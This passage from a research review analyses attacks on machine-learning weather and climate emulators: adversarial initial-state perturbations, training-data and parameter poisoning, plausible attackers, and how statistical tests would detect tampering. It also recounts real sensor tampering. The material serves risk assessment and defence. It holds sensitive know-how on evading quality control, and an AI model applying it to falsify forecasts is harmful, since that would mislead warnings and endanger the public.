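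This is good evidence that the Berlin attack relies partly on GenCast's own errors. It is weaker evidence that the guided changes are physically possible, because GenCast is used both to make the changes and to check them. If GenCast has learned something false about rain, a perturbation that exploits it could still look normal by this measure. GraphCast provides a more independent check, but it was also trained on ERA5, and the comparison covers only three examples.

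### Are physics-based models vulnerable too?

Weather services already do much of the calculation needed to attack a physics-based model, although Mahendran and colleagues judged such attacks unfeasible. In 4D-Var, the adjoint model supplies the gradient used to bring a short forecast closer to the observations. In principle, an attacker could use the same method to bring the forecast closer to a false storm. ECMWF runs 4D-Var and calculates singular vectors for its ensemble, so such calculations can fit into a forecasting schedule.

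Adjoint code is also available outside the weather services. WRF has an open-source adjoint model called WRFPLUS, which *Maximizing simulated tropical cyclone intensity with action minimization* (2019) used to strengthen a simulated cyclone. *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* (2025) used it to calculate optimal perturbations. Ueyama and colleagues cite earlier weather-control studies that used physics-based models to look for changes that would weaken storms or rain. None of this work was an attack, but it involves much of the same calculation as one.

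An adjoint may not be necessary. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) describes a method that finds the growing patterns by running the ordinary forecast model repeatedly from slightly altered states. The method applies to both neural-network and physics-based models, although the published demonstration uses Pangu-Weather. Each run would take far more computing with a physics-based model.

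The white paper is right that the work is much harder than with an emulator, partly because an adjoint model takes a long time to develop. Hakim and Agrawal explain that the traditional method also needs a new full forecast and a new linear approximation whenever the perturbation grows too large for the old approximation. According to Pu and colleagues, earlier studies that calculated optimal perturbations for typhoons usually covered less than 48 hours because longer periods required too much computation. Pu and colleagues used FuXi to search over five days, with 200 cycles for each storm.

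"Unfeasible" is therefore too strong. An organisation with a supercomputer and a working adjoint model could calculate a harmful perturbation for a physics-based forecast a day or two ahead. An attacker without these would find an emulator far easier to attack than a physics-based model. Nobody has measured how large a false storm a perturbation could produce in a physics-based model within the limit that Imgrund and colleagues set for GenCast.

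## Who could carry out such an attack on an operational forecast?

No one is known to have targeted a weather emulator, but people have tampered with weather instruments for money, and intruders have reached a weather service's satellite systems. None of them needed to understand neural networks, but the attack on GenCast would be much harder to carry out.

### Tampering that has already happened

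On the evening of 15 April 2026, Météo-France, the French weather service, recorded a temperature jump from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport. Humidity fell abruptly at about the same time. The day's highest reading until then had been 18.8 °C, in the late afternoon. The station had recorded a similar jump of 4 °C on the evening of 6 April. Polymarket, an online betting site, used this station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Bets for these two days totalled about $1.4 million, more than twice the usual volume (Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026)).

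One trader staked $119 on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, about 180 times the stake, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Euronews (2026) reports that on 6 April a user made almost €30,000 by betting that the temperature would exceed 21 °C when most people expected 18 °C.

Outsiders helped uncover the anomaly. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies insurance policies that pay out based on the airport's readings, reported it to Météo-France. Members of a French weather forum and other traders also questioned the readings, and an analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police, citing "physical findings" on one of its instruments (DL News). A French weather association suspects a betting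 scam (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*). Unconfirmed online rumours suggest that somebody used a portable heat source.

Police were still investigating in late April, and no arrest appears to have become public since. Polymarket now settles its Paris bets with readings from another airport. In July, France ordered internet providers to block the site as part of its fight against illegal betting (Lellouche, 2026, *En bloquant Polymarket, les autorités françaises censurent une source d'information*). A week before the suspected tampering made the news, Carrier Management (2026) had described critics' fears that weather betting would lead people to sabotage stations.

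Federal crop insurance in the United States pays farmers when less rain falls than usual. In an older case, two Colorado farmers covered or damaged rain gauges, some of them NOAA's, between July 2016 and June 2017 so that the gauges would record too little rain. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, reports that they agreed to pay more than $6.5 million and received prison sentences of two and six months.

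The September 2014 intrusion at NOAA went further into the forecasting system. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, an attacker entered through internet-connected systems and eventually compromised important internal systems at the division that supplies satellite data. On 22 October, the US National Weather Service announced that its models were not receiving a full feed of satellite data, which NOAA attributed to "unscheduled maintenance" (Dark Reading). PBS's *Chinese hackers breach U.S. weather system* (2014) reports that security teams had sealed off the data to contain the breach, making long-range forecasts less accurate. A NOAA spokesman said forecasts still reached the public (Security Magazine's *U.S. Weather System Hacked* (2014)).

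A member of Congress said NOAA had told him that the attack came from China, but little public evidence supports this. *Chinese hackers breached the federal weather network* (2014) reports no evidence that the attackers tried to alter the data. The forecasts suffered from missing data rather than false data.

None of these people targeted an emulator, and no emulator was in operation in 2014. In Paris and Colorado, the money depended on the measurement, so nobody had a reason to change a forecast.

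### Would the attacker have the right model?

Imgrund and colleagues assume white-box access, which is realistic if a service runs a published model unchanged. Mahendran and colleagues regard model theft as largely irrelevant at ECMWF because it regularly publishes its models.

A service that fine-tunes a published model and keeps the new parameters private is harder to attack, because the attacker then has only grey-box access. Nobody appears to have tested how well a perturbation computed on a published weather model works on a fine-tuned version. It should work better than on an unrelated model, because the two versions share a design and most of their training. But fine-tuning changes how an emulator reacts to its input, as ECMWF found when a new version of its analyses made three fine-tuned emulators slightly less accurate. An attacker could also fine-tune the published model on public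 analyses, which would probably bring it closer to the service's version.

If the whole model is secret, the attacker has only black-box access. Imgrund and colleagues use 1,000 trials as a low estimate, which would take 500 days with a forecast every 12 hours and still take 250 days with one every six hours.

The attacker also can't run a secret model privately, so every trial means altering the real data that enter a live forecast. A search with 1,000 trials would require tampering with the data 1,000 times, and somebody might notice any of those changes. The weather also changes between trials, so a perturbation that nearly worked one day may do nothing the next. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that a black-box attacker would probably need a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many days, but they do not show that one exists for GenCast.

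Imgrund and colleagues consider it more feasible to build a substitute model. The attacker would collect the service's initial states and forecasts, train a network to predict the forecasts from the states, and compute the perturbation on this copy. They expect this to be slow as well, because the attacker can't choose the inputs and has to wait for the weather to produce them. A public archive of past states and forecasts would remove much of the wait, so keeping a model secret protects it less if the service publishes all its inputs and outputs. The perturbation would still have to work on the original model, and the mixed results of the Japanese rain study, which moved perturbations from GenCast to GraphCast, suggest that such transfer is unreliable.

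### What one satellite could change

Imgrund and colleagues assume that their attacker controls a single satellite in polar orbit. They altered the finished grid rather than any satellite readings, and argued that the change was small enough for one satellite to have caused it.

Their argument assumes about 100 satellites, so an average one contributes roughly 1% of the total observation error. This rough count comes from the documentation of ERA5, which covers decades of weather. If it includes satellites that have since stopped working, fewer are active on any one day, and an average one has more influence than the argument assumes. Satellites also carry very different instruments, so few are likely to be average.

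A more serious difficulty is that a 1% share of the error does not give an attacker control over 1% of the result. The one-number example of data assimilation shows why. Suppose that n instruments measure the same temperature, each with an expected error of 1 °C, and that the short forecast has the same expected error. If all these errors are independent, assimilation gives each instrument a weight of 1/(n + 1). An attacker who controls one instrument and wants to shift the estimate by an amount a must therefore falsify the reading by

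(n + 1) × a

The full budget in the GenCast study probably allowed changes of about 5% of the background error, or 0.05 °C in this example. The table shows how large an error in one reading would produce that shift.

| Instruments measuring the same temperature | Weight of each one | False change needed in one reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/101 | 5.05 °C |
| 20 | 1/21 | 1.05 °C |
| 5 | 1/6 | 0.30 °C |

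In this example, a genuine reading typically differs from the short forecast by about 1.4 °C. With 100 instruments, the attacker would have to falsify the reading by more than three times that amount, which quality control is designed to catch. With five instruments, the false change would be too small to distinguish from ordinary noise. The attacker's influence depends on how many other instruments observe the same thing at about the same time, rather than on the total number of satellites. One satellite could have a large influence over a poorly observed stretch of ocean but very little over Europe.

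How much the attacker must falsify the reading also depends heavily on the size of the budget. Taken literally, the researchers' wording would make the change to the grid 20 times smaller, and even with 100 instruments the attacker would have to falsify the reading by only 0.25 °C.

The attacker also needs to produce the right pattern. On GenCast's grid, Imgrund and colleagues could adjust roughly 80 numbers at each of 65,160 points, almost independently of one another. A satellite doesn't measure these numbers. It measures radiation, and assimilation works out what temperature and humidity would explain it, with much of the wind following indirectly. For small changes, the effect on the grid is approximately

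δX = K δy

where δy is the false change to the readings and K is a matrix that holds the influence of every reading on every grid value. The attacker chooses δy but can produce only the grid changes that K allows. Assimilation spreads each correction over neighbouring points and tends to keep wind, pressure and temperature in balance. Fine or unbalanced changes, such as those that FABLE favours, would mostly disappear.

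Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker controls observations, not the grid, but argue that a polar-orbiting satellite passes over every grid point about twice a day, that the attack adds only noise, and that their budget is conservative. These points address doubts about the reach of the perturbation and, if the 1% estimate holds, about its size. They do not show that any set of readings from one satellite could produce the pattern that misleads GenCast. Researchers could test this by falsifying one satellite's readings in a copy of an assimilation system and measuring how close the resulting grid comes to that pattern. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

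The same gap affects their evidence on quality control. They argue that their statistical test is stricter than anything a weather service could run and would still rarely detect the attack. But the test checks the finished grid for extra noise, whereas a service checks individual readings before assimilation. The table shows that a reading may have to change a hundred times as much as the grid does, so a perturbation that is undetectable on the grid could require readings that are plainly wrong.

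A perturbation that survived assimilation would probably be smooth and close to balance. It would then resemble the fast-growing patterns that Pu and colleagues calculated with FuXi more than the unconstrained changes in the GenCast study. The FuXi patterns also moved typhoons in a physics-based model. So although assimilation would make an attack much harder, one that got through might mislead both neural-network and physics-based models.

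### Keeping the forecast false

Weather services issue new forecasts several times a day, so an attacker would have to keep up the deception until people had acted on it. Imgrund and colleagues altered the data for one forecast at a time, which they acknowledge as a limitation of their study.

Suppose a service runs GenCast every 12 hours, and the attacker wants a false storm to appear in every forecast made from two days to 12 hours ahead. Each of these four forecasts starts from two states 12 hours apart, so the attacker has to alter five states in a row. The middle three states are each used in two forecasts, so the perturbation to each has to work in both.

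Later forecasts also leave less time for a small change to grow, but Ueyama and colleagues removed most of the extreme rain from forecasts only 12 hours after the altered state. However, they too altered the grid directly.

Imgrund and colleagues suggest that persistence could even help the attacker. Data assimilation starts from a short forecast, which carries earlier observations forward, including false ones. The attacker might therefore spread many smaller changes over a longer period. How much this helps depends on how quickly honest observations correct the error. Let a be the shift that the false readings cause in each round of assimilation, and r the share of an earlier shift that remains one round later. After many rounds, the total shift approaches

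a + ra + r²a + … = a / (1 − r)

If untampered observations count as much as the short forecast, and the shift doesn't grow between rounds, then r is one half and the total is 2a, so persistence doubles the effect. Where 100 accurate instruments measure the same thing, r is about 1% and almost nothing accumulates. A shift that grows quickly between rounds has a larger r, and if r reaches 1 the total no longer settles at a fixed value. Persistence therefore helps the attacker most in poorly observed regions and unstable weather, where a single satellite also has the most influence.

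An attacker can mainly influence decisions that people make early, before observations reveal that the forecast is wrong. As the date of a false storm approaches, satellite images and weather stations show that no storm is forming. Satellites also show a real cyclone, even if the forecast omits it. To affect an evacuation, an attacker might have to sustain the false forecast for several days. One or two false forecasts might be enough to affect day-ahead electricity trading.

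### Models that start from observations

Data assimilation is the biggest technical obstacle for an attacker who controls only instruments, but some new models do without it. ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP predicts future weather directly from observations, including satellite measurements of radiation. Aardvark, a research model described in *Nature* in 2025, also goes from observations to forecast without a separate assimilation step.

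The forecast is usually f(A(y)), where y is the observations, A is data assimilation and f is the emulator. An attacker who has the emulator can compute how the forecast depends on the grid, but must also work out how the grid depends on each reading. This is possible because 4D-Var uses an adjoint model, but it requires much of a weather service's own software and data. A direct-observation model replaces both steps with a network h, so the forecast is h(y). The attacker can then compute the gradient for every reading in one pass and change only the readings from instruments they control. Imgrund and colleagues expect that the same attack would then work on the observations themselves.

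This would remove the problem of producing the right pattern on the grid. An attacker would still need access to a satellite, and the service could still check the readings before using them. Unaltered readings from other instruments would also still enter the forecast, though without the explicit weights that assimilation gives them. A trained network might give one instrument more or less influence than a meteorologist would, and only testing could show which.

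Such a test would also be more realistic than the GenCast experiment. Researchers could let the attacker change only one satellite's readings, which would show whether a single satellite is enough to attack that model. No such test appears to have been published. AI-DOP and Aardvark are not in regular operation, but Google's WeatherNext 3 already takes live satellite images alongside ECMWF's analysis, so part of its input bypasses data assimilation.

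### Why poisoning is less likely

An attacker could instead corrupt the training data, which would avoid having to keep up with new forecasts every day. In a white paper for ECMWF, Mahendran and colleagues rate this data poisoning as less dangerous than evasion, because it requires access to a well-documented training archive and affects only future models.

The size of the training data also supports this ranking. Forty years of ERA5 at six-hour intervals contain about 58,000 states, so falsifying an entire year would change only 2.5% of them, and many institutions hold copies of the originals. Poisoning also doesn't suit most people with a motive to tamper, who need a particular error on a particular day. It might teach a model to underestimate a certain type of storm, but the attacker couldn't choose the date.

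The ranking is less certain for fine-tuning, which uses less data, taken from recent analyses. False observations that got through assimilation would stay in those analyses and could enter the next round of training. Poisoning also matters more when several institutes train a model together. In one simulation, one dishonest participant out of nine made the joint forecasts almost 2 °C too cold.

Mahendran and colleagues rate the risk of model poisoning, in which an attacker alters the network's parameters, even lower. The attacker would need access to the parameters, but an altered copy of a published parameter file could affect every service built from it. NOAA, for example, built its operational emulator from GraphCast's published parameters.

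### Ranking the attackers

The people most likely to tamper with weather data are not the most able to attack an emulator. The table lists possible attackers, from most to least able to carry out an attack like the one on GenCast.

| Attacker | Motive | Access | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Disrupting another country's warnings or plans | Its own satellites, or intrusion into networks | High |
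| Insider | A bribe or a grievance | Possibly the initial state itself | Varies |
| Energy or commodity trader | Profit from a small forecast error | None without outside help | Often high |
| Insurance fraudster | A payout that depends on measured weather | Nearby instruments | Low |
| Gambler | A payout that depends on one reading | One nearby instrument | Low |

Gamblers and fraudsters have the clearest record of tampering, or suspected tampering, but they would usually have little reason to attack an emulator. A single false weather reading can settle a bet or an insurance claim, whatever the forecast was. A gambler could in theory use a false forecast to move the odds before the result is known, but falsifying a global forecast would be far too difficult to be worth a profit of some $20,000.

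Traders have a better reason to target the forecast itself. Mahendran and colleagues point out that expected weather affects prices in agriculture, energy and commodities. Someone who knew that tomorrow's wind-power forecast was too high could buy electricity before the shortage became apparent. A modest error would be enough, and it would need a smaller perturbation than an extreme one, trigger no warning and look like an ordinary bad forecast. Trading firms employ people who could do the mathematics, but they don't control satellites or forecasting systems, so they would have to corrupt somebody who does. Other market participants would have to believe the false forecast, and many of them compare several models.

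Bribing insiders is an old method. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other US cities offered government weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify temperature records, as the historian Jamie Pietruska recounts in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*. Others altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to the newspapers, so the Weather Bureau asked editors to refuse any report with erasures.

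An insider today with permission to change the initial state would have the access that the GenCast study simulates. The false data would enter after quality control and assimilation, so the doubts about what one satellite can do would not apply. An outsider who broke into the same system would have the same access, and the 2014 intrusion shows that attackers can reach a weather service's internal systems. Anyone with this access could also alter the finished forecast, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. A perturbed initial state would be harder to discover than an altered forecast, because the service's own model would have produced the forecast and running it again from the same data would give much the same result.

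States come closest to combining motive, access and skill. Imgrund and colleagues doubt that typical cybercriminals could carry out their attack, but they consider it promising for governments. The United States, China, India, Japan and several European countries operate weather satellites, so their agencies could falsify data from their own instruments before sharing them, without having to break into anything. Nextgov's *Another U.S. Satellite Hack Traced to China* (2014) also describes earlier attempts by suspected Chinese hackers to probe several US Earth observation satellites. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the growing use of AI in military decisions makes corrupting an opponent's data a possible strategy, with consequences for civilian data too.

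A government would still take a considerable risk by falsifying its own satellite readings. Other weather services keep the readings they receive and can compare them with those of neighbouring satellites. If they found a pattern of falsification, they could exclude the country's instruments and might cut off its access to their data. The country's own forecasts could also suffer unless it kept a clean copy of the readings. A state could also do damage by withholding its observations, which needs no secret calculation, but everyone would see who was responsible. An adversarial perturbation is attractive because the victim might never be able to prove it. Mahendran and colleagues do not rule out that a state would manipulate its own satellites at a time of geopolitical tension, but they call the worst case, in which such tampering causes forecasters to miss a disaster, very unlikely.

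## How does the threat differ for climate emulators?

A climate emulator simulates decades at a time from inputs that its users mostly choose themselves. It does not use current satellite readings, so an attacker cannot mislead it by falsifying them. Some emulators, such as ACE2, simulate the weather in six-hour steps. ACE2 requires one starting state, plus sea-surface temperatures, sea ice and the carbon dioxide level for the whole period. Other emulators calculate the climate directly from greenhouse-gas and aerosol emissions, without simulating daily weather. Downscaling models add local detail to a coarse projection.

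| | Weather emulator | Climate emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Today's observations, after data assimilation | An emission scenario or ocean temperatures |
| New inputs | Several times a day | Once per study |
| Time for checks before use | Hours at most | Months |
| Comparison with reality | Within days | After decades |
| What a false result could affect | Warnings, evacuations, energy trading | Insurance, property values, climate policy |

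### What an attacker could change

The attack on GenCast worked by changing the initial state. Over decades this mostly stops working, because the atmosphere is chaotic and the initial state has almost no effect on a thirty-year average. The gradient also stops being useful. If small differences double every two days, they grow 32-fold in ten days, but in a year they would grow by a factor with 55 digits. A gradient that large describes only the effects of changes far too small for a computer to represent.

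Seasonal forecasts lie between weather forecasts and climate projections in their dependence on the initial state, because the ocean changes slowly. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, studied neural-network forecasts based on data from a simplified model of the tropical Pacific. They report that calculated perturbations can suppress extreme events, or turn near-neutral conditions into a strong El Niño or La Niña ten months later. They aimed to explain the network's predictions, but the result suggests that seasonal forecasts are more exposed to a false initial state than climate projections.

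A false emission figure or ocean temperature acts throughout the run, so its effect does not fade. However, some of these inputs contain few values, which limits how much an attacker gains by choosing the errors. In the linear example of a wind forecast with five million inputs, chosen errors had about 2,200 times the effect of random ones, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. A scenario with one carbon dioxide value per year from 2015 to 2100 has 86 values, so the factor is only about nine. Maps of ocean temperature contain far more values and would suit an attacker better.

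A quick test can also miss the long-term effect of changing carbon dioxide. Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, found that changing this input barely affected a single six-hour forecast by one version of ACE2. In a long run of another version, holding carbon dioxide constant removed about 86% of the 1995–2014 trend in the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, which rises as the air below it warms. Gavin's statement that no emulator is yet sensitive to carbon dioxide is therefore too broad, although an emulator may respond incorrectly. Anyone could catch a false carbon dioxide series by comparing it with the published scenario.

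An attacker who poisoned the training data would have to introduce a lasting false pattern. To remove a warming trend of 0.2 °C per decade from 36 years of data, the attacker would have to lower temperatures by a little more each year, reaching about 0.7 °C in the last year. That is less than the ordinary variation in daily weather at any one place, but it would be conspicuous in the annual global average, which scientists know to within about a tenth of a degree. A false trend in one region's rainfall would be harder to notice.

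Many climate emulators learn from physics-based simulations. CMIP6, the shared archive of simulations from the world's climate models, exceeds 16 petabytes. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) says one advantage of emulators is that users need to download and store less of this data. Those users would also have fewer of the original simulations at hand to compare with a suspicious result.

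Altering the model file would be more direct. Pantiukhin and colleagues, at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute, edited the parameters of published emulators to repair errors. They weakened 35 groups of ACE2's parameters by 10%, one group at a time. In 33 cases, this shifted the annual average climate more than slightly disturbing the unedited model did. A year later, the changed parameters could mostly no longer be identified from the climate.

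A targeted edit to Pangu-Weather reduced an average cold bias after 60 days from 2.09 to 0.78 °C. An attacker could presumably use the same method to add a bias, but choosing the resulting climate looks difficult. Pantiukhin and colleagues wrote down 41 predictions before running ACE2 for a year with edited parameters, based on how the edits affected the first forecast step, and only 12 came true.

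### Who would gain, and who would notice

A property developer on a low-lying coast would benefit from a projection of little flooding, and an insurer could use a projection of severe flooding to justify higher premiums. A government or industry that opposes emission cuts would prefer a projection of slow warming. None of them needs an adversarial attack, because they can pick the emulator or emission scenario that gives the answer they want, which is easier and usually legal. Emulators that nobody has tampered with already disagree so much that, in a benchmark with uniformly warmer oceans, some showed cooling over land.

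Few decisions seem to depend on machine-learning climate emulators so far. Schmidt and colleagues examined the 60 papers that had cited the original ACE2 study by 15 June 2026 and found only two that used ACE2 in a practical application. The incentive to attack will grow if insurers and governments adopt these models.

Scientists have months to examine a projection before anyone acts on it. They can repeat the run, try other emulators or run the same scenario in a physics-based model. They can also test an emulator on the recent past. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) describes a comparison in which developers train atmosphere emulators on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, then simulate late 1978 to 2024 in one continuous run. The last ten years of the run test the emulator outside its training data.

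Observations reveal a false weather forecast within days, but nobody can yet check a climate emulator's projection for 2080 this way. Accurate results for 2024 do not guarantee accurate ones for 2080, and a false projection that passed every test on past data could influence building codes or insurance contracts for decades.

### Making a heat wave worse on purpose

The closest thing to an attack on a climate model is *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (Whittaker and Di Luca, 2025), a climate study of how much worse the Pacific Northwest heat wave of June 2021 could have been. During that heat wave, Lytton in western Canada reached 49.6 °C, breaking the national record by 4.6 °C.

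They used NeuralGCM, the hybrid model that Hakim and Agrawal later used for Hurricane Fiona, mainly on a 2.8° grid. Starting from ERA5 data for 21 June, eight days before the peak, they ran the model for 11 days and searched for an initial state that would make the last five days hotter. Their program minimised

L = β · T_ref / T + Σ λ_i (Δx_i / r_i)²

T is the near-ground temperature averaged over the target region and the five days, and T_ref is a fixed reference temperature. Because T is in the denominator, a hotter forecast makes the first term smaller. Δx_i is the change to variable i, such as temperature or humidity, and r_i is a typical value of that variable. The weights β and λ_i set the balance between a hotter forecast and smaller changes. This is the same kind of calculation as a targeted attack, but it penalizes larger changes instead of setting a fixed budget for them.

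The peak temperature averaged over the region was 37.0 °C after 50 cycles and 38.9 °C after 75 cycles in a separate search. Whittaker and Di Luca also ran an ordinary 75-member NeuralGCM ensemble for comparison. They measured a heat wave's intensity as the average amount by which the temperature exceeded the local 99th percentile during the event. By this measure, their hottest run was 3.7 °C more intense than the most extreme ensemble member. A search with a finer, 1.4° version of the model also produced higher temperatures than any member of its ensemble.

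The altered heat wave peaked at about the same temperature as the real one, which reached nearly 40 °C in ERA5. NeuralGCM had underestimated the event by about 6 °C from eight days ahead, so the search partly made up for the model's error. It also made the heat last longer. The search did not find an upper limit on the heat. Both searches used the same relative weights for heat and the size of the change, so the longer one probably became hotter because it ran for more cycles.

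*Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* changed the initial temperature by at most about 5 °C at any point, and the eastward wind by at most 5.6 metres per second in the hotter run and 8.4 in the other. Members of the ordinary ensemble differed from their average by up to 7.6 °C and 12.7 metres per second. One referee accepted the smaller changes as a sign of plausibility, while another asked what had caused the extreme heat, since wind and humidity during the event stayed mostly within the ensemble's range.

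The comparison with the ensemble is a loose test. The ensemble's spread comes from random changes inside NeuralGCM, not from errors in measuring the atmosphere, and individually ordinary changes can still form a very unusual pattern. A 5 °C change in a well-observed region would probably also be too conspicuous for an attacker to use.

Whittaker and Di Luca use the method as a scientific tool to create a "storyline", a physically consistent account of how an extreme event could unfold, to help people prepare. Finding such rare events by chance can take a huge ensemble. They penalise large changes to keep the event plausible, not to hide the changes, and they publish what they altered. They also recommend testing the altered states in a conventional physics-based model. Froelich and Engelke write that the same method can distort an operational forecast or help scientists understand real events,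 and they call the altered initial states adversarial examples in both cases.

The experiment used an 11-day weather forecast, despite the model's name, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone could falsify a projection for 2050.

### Emulators in unfamiliar climates

Climate emulators must also work under out-of-distribution conditions, meaning conditions that their training data do not contain. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (Navarro, Wolf and colleagues, March 2026) tested three networks that calculate temperature and precipitation from emissions. The networks were U-Net and ConvLSTM, which are fairly simple designs, and ClimaX, a transformer already trained on a large collection of climate simulations.

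Navarro and colleagues trained all three for this task on simulated data from 1850 to 2014, then tested them on 2015–2023 and on two scenarios up to 2100, one with low emissions (SSP1-2.6) and one with very high emissions (SSP5-8.5). The table shows how much the error changed from its level on held-out data for 1850–2014. The figures are for simulations from the physics-based model EC-Earth3. The changes for a second physics-based model had the same signs but were smaller.

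| Network and variable | 2015–2023 | Low emissions | High emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, temperature | −2.9% | −3.6% | −3.9% |
| ConvLSTM, temperature | −3.6% | −4.2% | −4.6% |
| ClimaX, temperature | +4.8% | +4.6% | +8.2% |
| U-Net, precipitation | +2.3% | +4.2% | +7.2% |
| ConvLSTM, precipitation | +1.9% | +3.8% | +6.7% |
| ClimaX, precipitation | +5.2% | +4.8% | +8.4% |

ClimaX deteriorated most but still had the lowest error in every test. The percentages are hard to interpret because all three networks started with high errors, ranging from 0.8 to 1.1, while the best emulators achieve 0.2 to 0.3. ClimaX's precipitation error rose from 0.793 to 0.860 in the high-emission scenario, an increase of about 8%. The same absolute increase would be 27% for an emulator that started at 0.25. Given these high errors, which Navarro and colleagues acknowledge, their results support the conclusion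 that precipitation is harder to extrapolate than temperature more strongly than the conclusion that simple networks are safer.

In May, a larger Oxford study, *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), used the seasons as a substitute for climate change. The researchers first trained up to 200 small networks per region to predict monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, networks that coped better with a switch from the cool to the warm season also tended to cope better with a switch from 1979–1988 to 2019–2025.

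They then tested seven types of network that replace one part of a physics-based climate model, the small-scale processes such as clouds and convection. They trained each type on one season in one of four regions, with three random starts, which gave 336 trained networks. Testing each on the other three seasons gave 1,008 results. To allow for the fact that some seasons are harder to predict, they divided each error by that of a network trained on the test season itself:

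relative error = error of the winter-trained network in summer / error of the summer-trained network in summer

The relative error is the first error divided by the second, so errors of 3 and 2 give a relative error of 1.5. The energy distance between the two seasons' data is zero when their distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Across regions, seasons and types of network, the relative error rose on average with the energy distance, though not for every output variable.

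Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to work beyond its training data. That conclusion is broader than their evidence, which covers seven designs and one simulated dataset. A network trained only on winter data is also at a greater disadvantage than a real emulator, which trains on every season.

Models of radiation at the Earth's surface showed a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A simple physical formula with 38 adjustable parameters was least affected by a change of season but was the least accurate in the season used for training. A set of small networks, with separate ones for clear and cloudy skies, was more accurate than the formula and more robust than the ordinary networks.

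### Why fragility is not vulnerability

Out-of-distribution tests and attacks measure different things. The tests measure the average error over a new set of conditions, whereas an attacker looks for the largest error within a small distance of normal conditions:

error in a new climate = average of E(x) over conditions x from that climate

error under attack = maximum of E(x + δ) over all changes with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

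An emulator can be inaccurate when its input changes a lot but stable when its input changes slightly, or the reverse. An emulator that warms correctly as carbon dioxide rises to 420 parts per million and then stops warming would be badly wrong at 800 parts per million, yet changing the input by one part per million would hardly alter its answer. GenCast, by contrast, forecasts ordinary weather well but fails when somebody makes a tiny, calculated change to its input.

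The high-emission scenario is also public, and everyone who uses it knows that it lies outside past experience. An adversarial input, by contrast, would stay so close to normal data that it would barely change the energy distance. Fragility could still help an attacker indirectly, because when emulators that have not been tampered with give widely different answers for a warmer world, one more odd result attracts little suspicion.

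### No direct test so far

Nobody appears to have published an adversarial or poisoning attack on a climate emulator or a climate downscaling model. *Feature Importance in a Deep Learning Climate Emulator* (2021) had already warned that developers cannot assume a neural network is robust, although it expected climate emulators to have an easier task than image classifiers because their data are more uniform and better controlled.

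The nearest experiment is in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026), which perturbed the weather inputs of river-flow models for 1,347 German catchments, using the one-step gradient method that Zhang and colleagues used on FourCastNet. The attack made the simulated flow less accurate, but catastrophic failures were rare. The neural networks were generally more robust than HBV, a conventional model that represents a catchment with a few simplified physical processes. Errors grew roughly in proportion to the size of the perturbation, and random perturbations produced similar patterns.

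The result in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* is evidence against the assumption that a neural network must be easier to attack than a conventional model, but it does not apply directly to climate emulators. A river model for one catchment has far fewer inputs than a global emulator, so an attacker has fewer small changes to combine. HBV, a conventional hydrological model, is also much simpler than a physics-based climate model.

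## Which defences could work?

A weather service could try to detect altered data, compare forecasts from several models, train its emulator to resist attacks, or keep attackers away from the data and the model. For weather emulators, researchers have mostly tested detection, and the other defences are still largely proposals.

### Looking for extra noise

Imgrund and colleagues calculated how often an ideal statistical test would notice their attack on GenCast. A perturbation raises the variance of the error in the initial state from σ_b², that of the background error, to σ_b² + ε². A chi-square test for variance takes the measured variance s² of n error values and computes

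T = n · s² / σ_b²

Without an attack, T is close to n. The test raises an alarm when T is too high to be plausibly due to chance. The calculation favours the defender because it assumes that the normal error variance never changes and that the defender knows it exactly.

For each target, the team estimated the least noise that would push the forecast over the threshold for extreme weather, and then the probability that the test would detect that much noise.

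| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Berlin attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, because detection rates depend on the false-alarm rate the defender accepts, which the paper does not state. A test of this kind detects attacks at least as often as it raises false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can be no higher than the 0.20% detection rate for rain.

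A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would fit the other figures well. A variance estimated from n independent values has a typical relative error of √(2/n), or 0.063% for five million values. Attacks on extreme wind and temperature needed about 0.08% of added noise. If that figure is the increase in total variance, as the published detection rates suggest, a test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would detect these attacks 3.4% of the time.

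With two initial states a day, a 0.1% false-alarm rate means less than one false alarm a year. At a 5% rate, or one false alarm every ten days, the test would detect about 35% of attacks on wind and temperature, but only about 8% of those on rain. Even at the 0.1% rate, it would detect about 80% of attacks that used the full budget. The low detection rates therefore apply to forecasts that only just become extreme, not to the added winds of 111 km/h.

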